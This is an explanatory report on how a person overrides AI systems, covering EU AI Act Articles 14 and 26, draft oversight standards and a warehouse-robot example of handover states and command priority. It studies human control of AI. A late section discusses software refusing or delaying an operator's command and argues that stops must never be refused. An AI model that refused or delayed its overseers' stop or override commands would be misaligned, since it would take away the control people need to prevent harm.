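# Human override of AI systems: what a standard would have to specify and which sectors would need it

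## What it means for a person to override an AI system

To override an AI system is to replace what it has decided or is doing with a human decision. A radiologist who rewrites an AI-generated scan report does this, and so does a driver who takes the wheel back from driving software. The phrase "overriding human control" can mean human control that prevails over the machine, which is what laws and policies calling for human override mean, or it can mean a machine prevailing over human control. Automatic emergency braking is an example of the second meaning, because software applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision, even if the driver has done nothing. A driver can usually cancel the braking, for instance by pressing hard on the accelerator, but in practice it happens too fast for real-time correction, as Baum and Laux point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*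 (2026), a paper on the positions a human can hold in an automated process.

Overriding is part of what regulators call human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they divide it into monitoring and intervening. An override is an intervention, but it depends on monitoring because a person must notice an error before correcting it. Gaube and colleagues also count retraining or redesigning a model as intervention, but these change the system's future outputs rather than the current one. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report before anyone acts on it is overriding the system, whereas an engineer who retrains the model after seeing accuracy drift over several hundred reports is making a slower, more general intervention.

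A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates the distinctions. It carries goods at 2 metres per second, and its AI software picks the route and avoids obstacles. An operator in another room watches through the robot's camera and has two commands, steer and stop. The robot travels 2 metres for every second that passes before a command takes effect. Baum and Laux use a similar case, in which a safety operator follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard.

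### Four kinds of intervention

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a separate clause for each of these four functions, which are easy to confuse but require quite different capabilities in the system.

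A person disregards an output by not acting on it. For example, a radiologist might look at a possible haemorrhage that an AI tool has flagged on a head scan, see that it is an imaging artefact, and move on. The tool needs no special function for this. It carries on as before, which is harmless as long as its output is only advice. Disregard is of little use with the warehouse robot. The operator can ignore a route suggestion on a screen, but a robot already rolling towards someone will keep moving if the operator ignores it.

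In the narrow sense, a person overrides an AI system by replacing its output with a different one. A radiologist changes the system's finding in a report, or a warehouse operator sends a robot down the fourth aisle when the software had chosen the seventh. The system then has to accept the human's version, carry it out and keep to it. If the robot turns into the fourth aisle and then recalculates a route back to the seventh, the operator has only caused a detour. More loosely, "override" covers any intervention in which the human prevails.

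Reversing an output means undoing its effects after someone or something has acted on it. An operator can order the robot to fetch back a crate it put on the wrong shelf, but can't undo the injury if it has run over someone's foot. How much can be reversed depends more on what the output has caused than on the interface. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises against relying on after-the-fact correction in high-risk uses because harm to a person may be hard to undo. In one of its worked examples, a smart insulin pump, a doctor checks each proposed dose before the patient takes it.

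The remaining intervention moves the whole system into a safe state. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international specification, defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". Uncertain states count as unsafe. For the robot, a safe state will usually be standing still, but a robot that stops across a fire exit is still a hazard. In hospitals, the equivalent can be an administrative act. Gaube and colleagues describe a clinical lead who suspends an AI tool for the kinds of case where it has been going wrong.

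*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an interdisciplinary study of what overseers need, links these powers to two conditions. One is self-control, and the other is causal power, which means that the overseer's action changes what happens. Disregarding advice takes mostly self-control, while replacing, reversing and stopping require causal power, which an engineer has to build.

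### Approval, supervision and nobody watching

How much an override can do also depends on the person's role in the process. A human is usually described as "in the loop" if they approve each action, and "on the loop" if they supervise and step in when necessary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the older term, "human in the loop", to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training data.

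Baum and Laux propose to drop the spatial picture and ask what the person's contribution causes. Under approval, the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. Under supervision, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent, change or override the result. If the operator is away, the warehouse robot waits when it needs approval for each trip, but sets off when the operator only supervises.

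The difference between requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto can be easy to miss. Baum and Laux observe that on an older and influential scale of automation, one level has the computer act if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Although the levels are adjacent, they differ in kind causally, because at the second the computer acts if the human does nothing. A designer who replaces an "approve" button with a ten-second countdown to veto has made that change, even if the screen looks much the same.

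Requiring a person's approval before a system acts is often safer when waiting is harmless. But delay can cause harm, for example when a patient needs insulin, and a person who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour may end up clicking through them. Baum and Laux argue that someone who approves everything without judgment is a necessary link in the process but not an overseer. A well-prepared supervisor who approves nothing in advance may protect people better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining the arrangements according to what is at stake, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

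Some systems run with no human watching, but people still shape their behaviour by setting limits beforehand, such as a speed cap and a list of closed aisles for the robot. Baum and Laux count this as anticipatory corrective influence, provided that someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. John McDermid, who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, goes further in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). He writes that human control of AI is always possible, because people can still decide whether to deploy a system when nobody could intervene in time. That decision can fairly be called control, but it isn't an override, because the manager who approved the robot months earlier cannot turn it away from a worker in its path.

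A single machine can combine all of these. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes on its own in an emergency, though the driver may be able to adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which function one is asking about.

The labels also have different meanings in different sources. AESIA uses "human on the loop" for review after the action, with a possibility of reversing it. For Baum and Laux, the classic case is a person who watches in real time and can intervene at once, and periodic review is a slower variant that alters only later decisions. A rule that required a human on the loop without defining the term might produce a warehouse operator who can stop a machine before a collision, or an auditor who reads last week's logs and cannot.

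### What a technical standard adds

"Humans should remain in control of AI" is a principle, which states a goal. McDermid complained in 2019 that many such principles call for human control but leave open what it means, how to design for it and how to be confident that it works. A law turns the goal into a duty that authorities can enforce, often in wording nearly as general. A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree on terms, requirements and often test methods for a kind of product or process, in enough detail for a manufacturer to build to it and an outsider to check the result.

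International standards come largely from ISO and IEC, two organisations whose committees bring together experts from national standards bodies. European standards often start with a request from the European Commission. A committee then writes a draft, the national bodies comment on it, and it has no standing until they adopt it. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion draft on the logging of AI systems, carries a warning that nobody may yet refer to it as a European Standard. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but under EU law a company that follows certain officially cited standards is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement, so the details of those standards matter.

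The detail matters because "a human can intervene" is too vague to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine an auditor's checklist with an item for whether the system has a stop button. The warehouse robot would pass even if its radio link took three seconds to carry the command, while the robot travelled another 6 metres. It would also pass if the person on the night shift had no permission to use the button, or if the robot restarted by itself ten seconds after stopping. In each case a human can, in some sense, intervene. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

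A requirement for human override becomes testable when it names a person, a time limit and a result. For example, a standard could require that when the operator on duty presses stop, a fully loaded robot moving at 2 metres per second comes to rest within one second and stays there until the operator releases it. The one-second limit is only an illustration, but a tester with a loaded robot and a stopwatch could check whether the robot meets it. The time limit also restricts how far the robot can travel. If the command takes half a second to arrive and the robot brakes evenly for the other half, it travels 1 metre before braking and another half metre while braking. Whether 1.5 metres is acceptable depends on how close people come to the robot, which can be measured.

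Such a test measures the machine and reveals little about the person. ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability: the system must show the controller enough of its state to be controlled, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. The stopwatch test checks only that the robot carries out instructions. A robot with a frozen camera picture could pass even if its operator still saw an empty aisle when the aisle was no longer empty. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee human control either, because the "controller" in this specification may be a human or another external agent, such as a separate safety program. ISO/IEC therefore treat controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

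The requirements for the person are harder to specify than those for the system. McDermid holds that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills, and that the knowledge should come from a source other than the system. An operator who knows only what the robot's software reports about the aisle has little basis for disagreeing with it. Gaube and colleagues add that the person needs authority and willingness to act. Langer and colleagues suggest testing overseers by having them watch a system for a set period and recording whether they catch and correct its errors. They concede that such studies are expensive and that a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

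A standard for overrides therefore has to answer six questions, here with the robot as the example:

- Who may override? The operator on duty is the obvious choice, but a worker standing in the aisle may see the danger first.
- When must the override be available, and how quickly must it take effect? The answer should start from the hazard, because a limit that suits a robot in an empty storeroom may be useless in a busy packing area.
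- By what means does the command reach the machine? A button on a remote screen depends on software and a radio link. A switch on the robot's body doesn't need the link, but someone has to be within reach of it.
- With what effect? Steering the robot elsewhere, sending it back for a misplaced crate and bringing it to a standstill are different functions, and a system may need some of them and not others.
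- What follows? Somebody has to decide whether the robot may restart by itself, and what it does if it asks for help and the operator never replies.
- How does anyone prove it? A manufacturer can time a stop on a test floor. Showing that a tired operator, six hours into a quiet shift, would have pressed the button takes another kind of evidence.

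## What current law and standards require

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act make human override a legal duty, but only for high-risk systems. Article 14 sets design requirements for the provider, usually the company that sells the system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer, such as a hospital or a warehouse firm, uses it. As of December 2026, neither article has started to apply.

An AI system can be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists fields such as recruitment, policing and border control. It can also be high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, and the AI is that product or a safety component of it. The warehouse robot would be high-risk only under the product rule, if at all.

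### What the provider must build

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the robot, the provider would build in a stop function, and the deployer would follow a rule that somebody must stay at the screen whenever the robot moves.

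Points (a) to (c) of paragraph 4 require that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Awareness is a modest goal, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

Points (d) and (e) concern action. Point (d) covers the decision, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) covers the stop function.

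The power not to use the system is less well known than the other powers and easy to overlook. It applies before the system produces any output, for example when a radiologist decides to read an unusual scan without the AI tool. A hospital that sends every scan through the tool automatically would presumably need to give her a way to bypass it.

Point (d) is less clear about how many of these powers a single system must have, because it joins its verbs with "or". If the overseer makes the choice, the system has to support disregarding, overriding and reversing. If the provider does, it could offer disregard alone, which costs almost nothing to build. The first reading fits the grammar better, because the sentence describes what a person must be able to decide. But paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider could use those words to justify leaving a function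 out. That defence would be weak for the warehouse robot, because paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the risk, and disregard alone would hardly do so.

Neither point sets a time limit. Point (e) requires that the system halt in a safe state, and a robot whose stop command takes three seconds to arrive still does so eventually. An authority that objected would have to argue from paragraph 3 that three seconds is too long for a machine moving among people. The authority might well win, but the provider would have had no set limit to test the robot against beforehand. Article 14 also leaves open whether the robot may restart by itself, and whose command prevails if two people give conflicting ones.

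The EU AI Act is more precise about human oversight of remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance from camera images. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it. An auditor can therefore check how many people confirmed the match, whether they were qualified, and whether they confirmed it before the deployer acted. The rule covers only approval and doesn't give anyone a way to interrupt a system that is already acting. The two-person requirement also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

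### What the deployer must add

Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This addresses cases where the person on duty has a stop button but no permission to press it. A warehouse firm would have trouble meeting the requirement if it assigned oversight to an untrained temp or told its operators never to stop a robot without calling a manager.

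The article doesn't define "support", which could include enough colleagues, enough time and a manager who doesn't punish false alarms. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. It sets no maximum number of robots per operator and no limit on how long a person may watch a screen without a break.

Deployers also have a duty that works more like an override of the whole system. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists suspending use when risks or malfunctions arise among the deployer's oversight tasks in Article 26. A clinical lead who suspends a faulty AI tool would be carrying out this duty. Suspension protects later patients but comes too late for the one whose scan revealed the problem, so it can't replace the powers in Article 14.

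The two articles depend on each other, because deployers work from the provider's instructions. If a provider hasn't built or described a way to reverse an output, even a hospital with excellent staff can't reverse it. Even a complete override function goes unused if the hospital assigns it to someone with 300 other alerts to clear that morning.

### When the duties start

In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, expected high-risk systems to start complying in August 2026. They did not have to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the digital omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due. Its recitals blame the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that were meant to supervise compliance. The new dates, which hold for Articles 14 and 26 alike,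 are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I.

The wording of Article 14 stayed the same, but the dates changed, and so did the number of systems that will be exempt for a while. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date falls under the new rules only if its design later changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers the type and model, not the individual unit, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of an imaging system in July 2028 can go on selling identical ones for years without adding any of the functions in Article 14. Because software changes often, the exemption may be short for products that receive large updates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

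Article 4, which already applies, touches on the overseer's knowledge. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since the omnibus, they need only take measures to support AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular person's level. Article 26, which does not yet apply, is stricter and requires whoever oversees a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. A firm that runs a general AI course for its employees may therefore satisfy Article 4 but not Article 26.

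The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and under the omnibus these must cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. It could use them to explain the "or" in point (d) or to give examples of adequate stopping times, but it doesn't have to go into that much detail.

### How far the Act reaches into each sector

How the AI Act applies to AI in products depends largely on which section of Annex I lists the relevant product law. For products under Section A laws, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own rules. For products under Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies, and the requirements have to be introduced through the product law itself. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

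The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only performance, convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that only finds the robot's shortest route might therefore be excluded, while software that detects people in the aisle would count. The route software would also count if it kept the robot out of closed aisles, because its failure could then injure someone.

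**Medical devices.** Under current law, high-risk AI devices will need the oversight functions of Article 14 from August 2028, but this may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law, which the European Parliament (2025) says is meant to reduce the burden on manufacturers. Part of the proposal would move medical devices to Section B. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that devices would then escape the high-risk requirements unless the Commission adopted a further act applying specific ones to them.

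The European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to make the same move faster, through the omnibus, Medical Device Network reported. But the Council of member-state governments wanted to keep both sets of rules in parallel, and its position prevailed, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. The move is now being debated again as part of the revision of device law. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support the move, while some want to add to the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements for devices. The Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

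Under the omnibus, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit certain AI Act requirements because a law in Section A already protects people equally well. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer might therefore be able to rely on device law for parts of its oversight design, but the hospital would still have to assign competent people with the authority to intervene.

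**Machinery.** The omnibus moved machinery, including the warehouse robot, from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and a few provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26 is not among these provisions and no longer applies to machinery directly. The robot's manufacturer will probably have to build in a way to stop it, but the AI Act will not require the warehouse firm to put a trained person in charge of stopping it. Any such duty will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

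**Vehicles and aircraft.** Cars and aircraft have separate approval regimes, under which an authority certifies each type before it enters service. The AI Act amends those regimes to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new rules for AI safety components. This is weaker than the instruction for machinery, where the new rules must reflect the requirements. The Commission could consider Article 14, conclude that a driver's existing controls are enough, and add nothing. In aviation, the omnibus extended the same instruction to seven further articles of the basic regulation to cover every relevant kind of rule. Member states may also allow road and air manufacturers to test AI in real conditions against the Act's requirements, including human oversight, even though those requirements don't bind the product directly.

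**Military systems.** The Act excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A transport drone sold to both armies and parcel firms is therefore still covered in its civil use. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to weapons, so any duty to keep a human override has to come from international law or national military policy.

A stop command from the same operator could have four different legal bases, depending on whether it halts an insulin pump, a warehouse robot, a car or an armed drone.

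### The draft European standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard is supposed to tell providers what Article 14 requires in practice. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for a set of these standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. One standard came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The published standard, listed as EN 18286 by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, covers a provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures and responsibilities.

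Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The original plan was to cover it with logging and transparency in the first part of the series, as VDE's title for that part shows. It is now a separate third part, written by the committee's working group on foundational and societal aspects. According to the page for the DIN draft's British counterpart, the document covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is "not specific to any particular sector". This makes it a horizontal standard, so its requirements have to suit a recruitment tool as well as an imaging system.

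The table of contents from DIN follows Article 14 closely in places. Besides the four clauses on intervention functions, it lists clauses on interpreting outputs, automation bias and remote biometric identification. An annex matches the clauses to the articles of the Act.

Elsewhere the draft covers subjects that Article 14 doesn't mention. It has clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible (as it often is with automatic emergency braking), on overload and conflict, and on testing for automation bias, which is separate from the clause on awareness of it. These are much the same gaps as in paragraph 4, so the drafters evidently saw them. The headings don't show how strict the clauses are. The "reaction timeframe" clause could set a limit in seconds, give a method for deriving one from the hazard, or merely require that one be written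 down, and these would protect the robot's operator to very different degrees.

The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. These categories would be useful even without strict requirements, because a provider that had to name the category could no longer rely on the ambiguous label "human on the loop".

DIN published the English text in Germany on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Two months later, neither DIN nor CEN and CENELEC appear to have announced a result. A positive result could lead to quick publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for late AI standards. If the enquiry goes well, the members skip the usual formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version.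 If the oversight draft takes this route, an engineer who objected in September that the clause on reaction time was too vague may have to wait until the second edition for a change. Providers would get a usable document sooner, possibly with known faults.

Even a published standard would give no presumption of conformity with Article 14 until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The oversight draft is also not self-contained, since one of its longest parts covers integration with risk management, the subject of a separate standard, prEN 18228. That standard reached the Commission as a finished draft only around the turn of the year, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

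Outsiders have had trouble following this work. DIN charges at least 105.20 euros for the oversight draft and gives away only the contents pages. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing these standards work more openly. Openness matters for overrides because if European rules set a time limit for stopping a system, it is more likely to appear in a standard than in the Act, and the people in the robot's path have a stake in that limit.

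### Controllability in the ISO/IEC specification

ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, the international specification on controllability, focuses on the machine. It is not tied to a particular law, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and is mainly guidance. It offers drafters a vocabulary. It adopts an engineering definition of control, in which somebody monitors a system's output, compares it with the expected output and corrects the difference. Under this definition, controlling the robot includes watching the camera as well as pressing the button.

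To be controllable, a system must show its state to the controller and carry out the controller's instructions. Both conditions depend on what counts as a state, so the specification includes advice on choosing states. Each state should mean something for the system's task, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. Suppose the robot's designers define "driving", "waiting for instructions" and "stopped by operator". If the screen shows "active" for the first two, the robot would fail the first condition, however good its brakes are, because the operator can't tell whether it is about to move or will stand still until somebody answers it.

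Several definitions separate things that everyday language runs together:

- A *control point* is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. The robot's steer and stop commands are two control points.
- A *span of control* is the subset of control points that serves a specific purpose. To bring the robot to a standstill, the stop command is enough.
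- A *transfer of control* hands control points from one controller to another. One party disengages and the other engages.
- The *cost of control* includes the time, energy and other resources that an intervention uses up, as well as its side effects on the surroundings.

By definition, transferring control is different from applying a control, so an operator can take over a robot's steering without yet having steered it. If the software has already given up control, the robot is moving with nobody guiding it. ISO/IEC recognise that uncertainty can arise on both sides during a transfer, and advise designers to plan the process to remove or reduce it. They say a transfer should ideally take place within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. What is reasonable depends on the machine, and a sector standard would have to set the figures.

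The specification also defines an *out of control state*, in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, and lists broken communications as one cause. This state is unsafe by definition. A manufacturer that adopted the definition would therefore have to treat a robot as unsafe if it lost its radio link while rolling down an empty aisle, even if no harm resulted.

The ISO/IEC specification treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that implements the AI and one that controls it. If a robot's own navigation software decides to brake, that isn't control in the specification's sense, because the decision came from the system under control. The controller can be a separate safety program or a person. A standard for human override that borrowed this definition would therefore have to add that the controller must be human for certain functions.

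ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft international standard numbered 42105, extends the controllability specification to cover human control and monitoring throughout a system's life. National bodies began a twelve-week ballot on it in November 2025, and the draft was open to public comment in Germany until February 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so a company could follow it and describe its arrangements in the same terms as its competitors, but an inspector would have little in it to enforce.

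### American and German groundwork

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations use it voluntarily to identify and manage AI risks. Item Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for doing so and make sure the people concerned understand it.

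This NIST item adds a trigger for intervention that Article 14 lacks, which is that the system has departed from its intended use. An organisation can prepare by writing down beforehand what would count as a departure, such as a robot entering a closed aisle or an imaging tool missing more bleeds than it did in trials. But the trigger is rather narrow. A robot may be working exactly as intended when a child wanders into the warehouse, and the operator still needs to stop it. NIST's three verbs are mostly about taking a system out of action or replacing it, and they suit a manager with a day to decide better than an operator with two seconds.

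In 2020, before most of these texts existed, DIN and its electrotechnical partner DKE published the first edition of the German standardisation roadmap on AI, which found that the interfaces between AI and people lacked clear definitions. The ISO/IEC terms for control points and transfer of control, which came four years later, supply some of the missing definitions. They describe the machine's side of the interface in some detail. The European draft now addresses the human side, including how much a person must see and how long that person has to react.

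The table shows what each text settles about an override and what it leaves to others.

| Text | Standing in December 2026 | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The overseer's powers over outputs and operation; a halt in a safe state; a check by two people for remote biometric identification | Time limits, priority between commands, restarting, test methods |
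| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, same dates; does not reach machinery, vehicles or aircraft | Competent, trained and supported overseers with authority; suspension of use when risks arise | Staffing levels, length of shifts, the meaning of "support" |
| prEN 18229-3:2026 | Draft; German enquiry closed in October 2026 | Nothing yet; has separate clauses on disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition and reaction timeframe | Final wording; anything specific to one sector |
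| ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 | Published, voluntary | Terms for control and its transfer; two conditions for controllability | Whether the controller is human; what counts as a reasonable time for a transfer |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105 | Draft guidance; ballot opened in November 2025 | Nothing yet; covers human control and monitoring over the whole life cycle | Binding requirements of any kind |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Manage 2.4 | Published, voluntary | Mechanisms and assigned responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system; a trigger | Speed, means of command, the state the system ends up in |

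## Who may override and how the command takes priority

The AI Act obliges deployers to give overseers authority, but it doesn't explain how a machine recognises that authority and acts on it. That depends on the command path, which is everything between the operator's action and its effect: button, radio link, software and motors. Taking over the warehouse robot involves five steps:

1. The system identifies the operator and checks that she may control this robot.
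2. She acts at a control point, for instance by pressing "take over" on her screen.
3. Her commands outrank those of the navigation software, so the motors follow her joystick and ignore the planned route.
4. The robot confirms who is in control, both on her screen and with a lamp that people in the aisle can see.
5. When she has finished, she hands control back through a separate, deliberate action.

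Confirmation matters because a request for control can get lost. The operator may then wrongly believe she is steering and mistake a left turn on the robot's own route for a response to her joystick. ISO/IEC say only that taking control "can" include confirmation, but an override standard should require it.

A command could realistically be lost before it reaches the machine. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary specification from the German car industry association, covers the messages between robots and the central software that directs them. Transport orders and immediate commands are both sent on a "best effort" basis, so the messaging protocol doesn't check whether they arrived. An operator who sent a stop command this way would know it had worked only when the robot's next status message reported it.

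The operator must take a deliberate action to return control to the software, because people let go of controls for many reasons. If the software resumed whenever she released the joystick, reaching for a ringing phone would send the robot back onto the route she had just steered it off.

### The robot as a state machine

Engineers often describe such behaviour as a finite state machine, a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The warehouse robot needs four states. The figures in the table are illustrative.

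| State | Trigger | Next state | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | An authorised operator requests control | Handover | Slows to 0.5 metres per second while the software keeps steering |
| Handover | The operator confirms and the link works | Manual | Switches steering from the software to the operator in one step |
| Handover | The person who made the request cancels it | The state before the request | Carries on as before |
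| Handover | The link drops, or nobody confirms within two seconds | Stopped | Brakes and reports the failed handover |
| Manual | The operator requests hand-back | Handover | Follows the operator while the software checks its position and route |
| Handover | The software reports that it is ready and the operator confirms | Automatic | Switches steering from the operator to the software in one step |
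| Manual | The link drops | Stopped | Brakes |
| Any | Anyone gives a stop command | Stopped | Brakes |
| Stopped | An authorised operator releases the stop and selects who will drive next | Handover | Stands still until the handover is complete |

The table contains no direct transition from "stopped" to "automatic", so the robot can't set off again until somebody has chosen who or what will drive it. The robot also slows down during a handover, so that it covers 1 metre in the two seconds allowed for confirmation instead of the 4 metres it would cover at full speed.

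An interrupted handover can leave the robot with no driver, or with two if the operator receives control before the software releases it. Banks face a similar problem with transfers, because money must not leave one account without reaching the other. The solution in computing is a transaction, which ISO/IEC define by four properties: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. For the robot, these would mean that the handover happens completely or not at all, that exactly one party has control before and after it, that a second operator's request can't interfere with the first, and that the result survives a restart. A robot that rebooted in the middle of an aisle would still have a record that a person had been driving it.

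Over a radio link, neither the robot nor the operator can be certain that their last message arrived. The robot should keep the authoritative record of who is in control because it drives the motors, and the operator's screen should show what the robot last reported and when. If they can't confirm in time who is in control, the robot should stop, even if stopping blocks the aisle. It should not return to automatic driving, because the operator probably asked for control when something looked wrong.

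VDA's rules on permissions are similar. When a robot needs the central software's approval, for example to leave its path and drive around an obstacle, it must treat the lack of a reply as a refusal. If an approval expires or the central software revokes it, the robot either returns the way it came or stops and waits for a person, depending on what the software has specified for that stretch.

The VDA 5050 specification defines manual driving but has no built-in procedure for remote takeover, so manufacturers usually add their own. *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, by Wagner, Toenning and colleagues, proposes a common extension with commands to start and stop remote driving. While a person drives, a separate service takes over control from the robot and reserves routes on its behalf, so that the traffic software can keep other robots clear. If remote driving interrupts a delivery,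 the robot may then wait, park or accept only one particular task, and the central software can skip the delivery, restart it or let the same robot finish it. Without such rules, a robot could resume the order that had caused the trouble as soon as manual control ended.

### Whose command wins

An operator can take over all of a system's functions or only some. For the robot, a sensible default is a partial takeover in which the operator steers and obstacle detection can still apply the brakes. But if the sensor mistakes a plastic strip curtain for a wall, the robot won't go through until the operator switches off the detection too, and then it won't brake automatically for a person standing behind the curtain.

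The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a rule for machines that must sometimes run with a protective device disabled. Selecting that mode must disable all other control modes, and hazardous functions may run only while someone holds the control and only in reduced-risk conditions. The machine's own sensors must not be able to trigger those functions. Under this rule, the operator could move slowly through the curtain while holding down a button, and the robot would stop when she released it.

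Several people may try to control the robot at once, such as the remote operator, the shift supervisor and a worker standing in the aisle. Giving priority to the most senior person is simple, but the supervisor may be looking at the wrong camera. It is safer to let one person steer at a time and require everyone else, whatever their rank, to request a handover. Averaging their commands would be worse than following either one, because the robot would hit a pallet if one person steered left around it and another steered right.

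Stopping needs a different rule, because an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while ignoring a stop command can result in someone losing a foot. Under the Machinery Regulation, the selected control mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop. For the robot, this suggests an order of priority: a stop command from anyone, then the person in control, then the central software, then the robot's own navigation. If the worker in the aisle presses stop while the remote operator pushes the joystick forward, the robot stops. Only someone who has checked the spot should be able to release the stop, since the operator's camera may not show why the worker pressed it.

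Whether the software may refuse or delay a command is harder to settle, but there are good reasons to let it. The operator's view may lag, so an instruction to turn can arrive after the robot has passed the junction. Every message in VDA's specification carries a timestamp and a running number, which would help a robot discard an old steering command. A late stop command is still worth carrying out. The specification also has robots reject orders they cannot process and report an error, which is reasonable because accepting them would mislead the operator.

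Letting the software refuse a command because of its own interpretation of the scene is much riskier, since the operator may be overriding it because that interpretation is wrong. A workable rule would forbid the software to refuse or delay a stop. The software could hold back a movement, but only if it displayed the reason at once and the operator could insist with a second, deliberate action. Insisting takes time, so a standard would have to limit the delay for each kind of machine.

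### Keeping intruders out

Anyone who can override a robot can also misuse it, so the system has to check who is giving the command. The operator can log in at the start of a shift, so that the controls respond immediately in an emergency without asking for a password. The authorisation should lapse when she leaves the desk. If it lapses in the middle of a manoeuvre, the system should give a warning and then bring the robot to a controlled stop, so that it doesn't carry on with nobody in charge.

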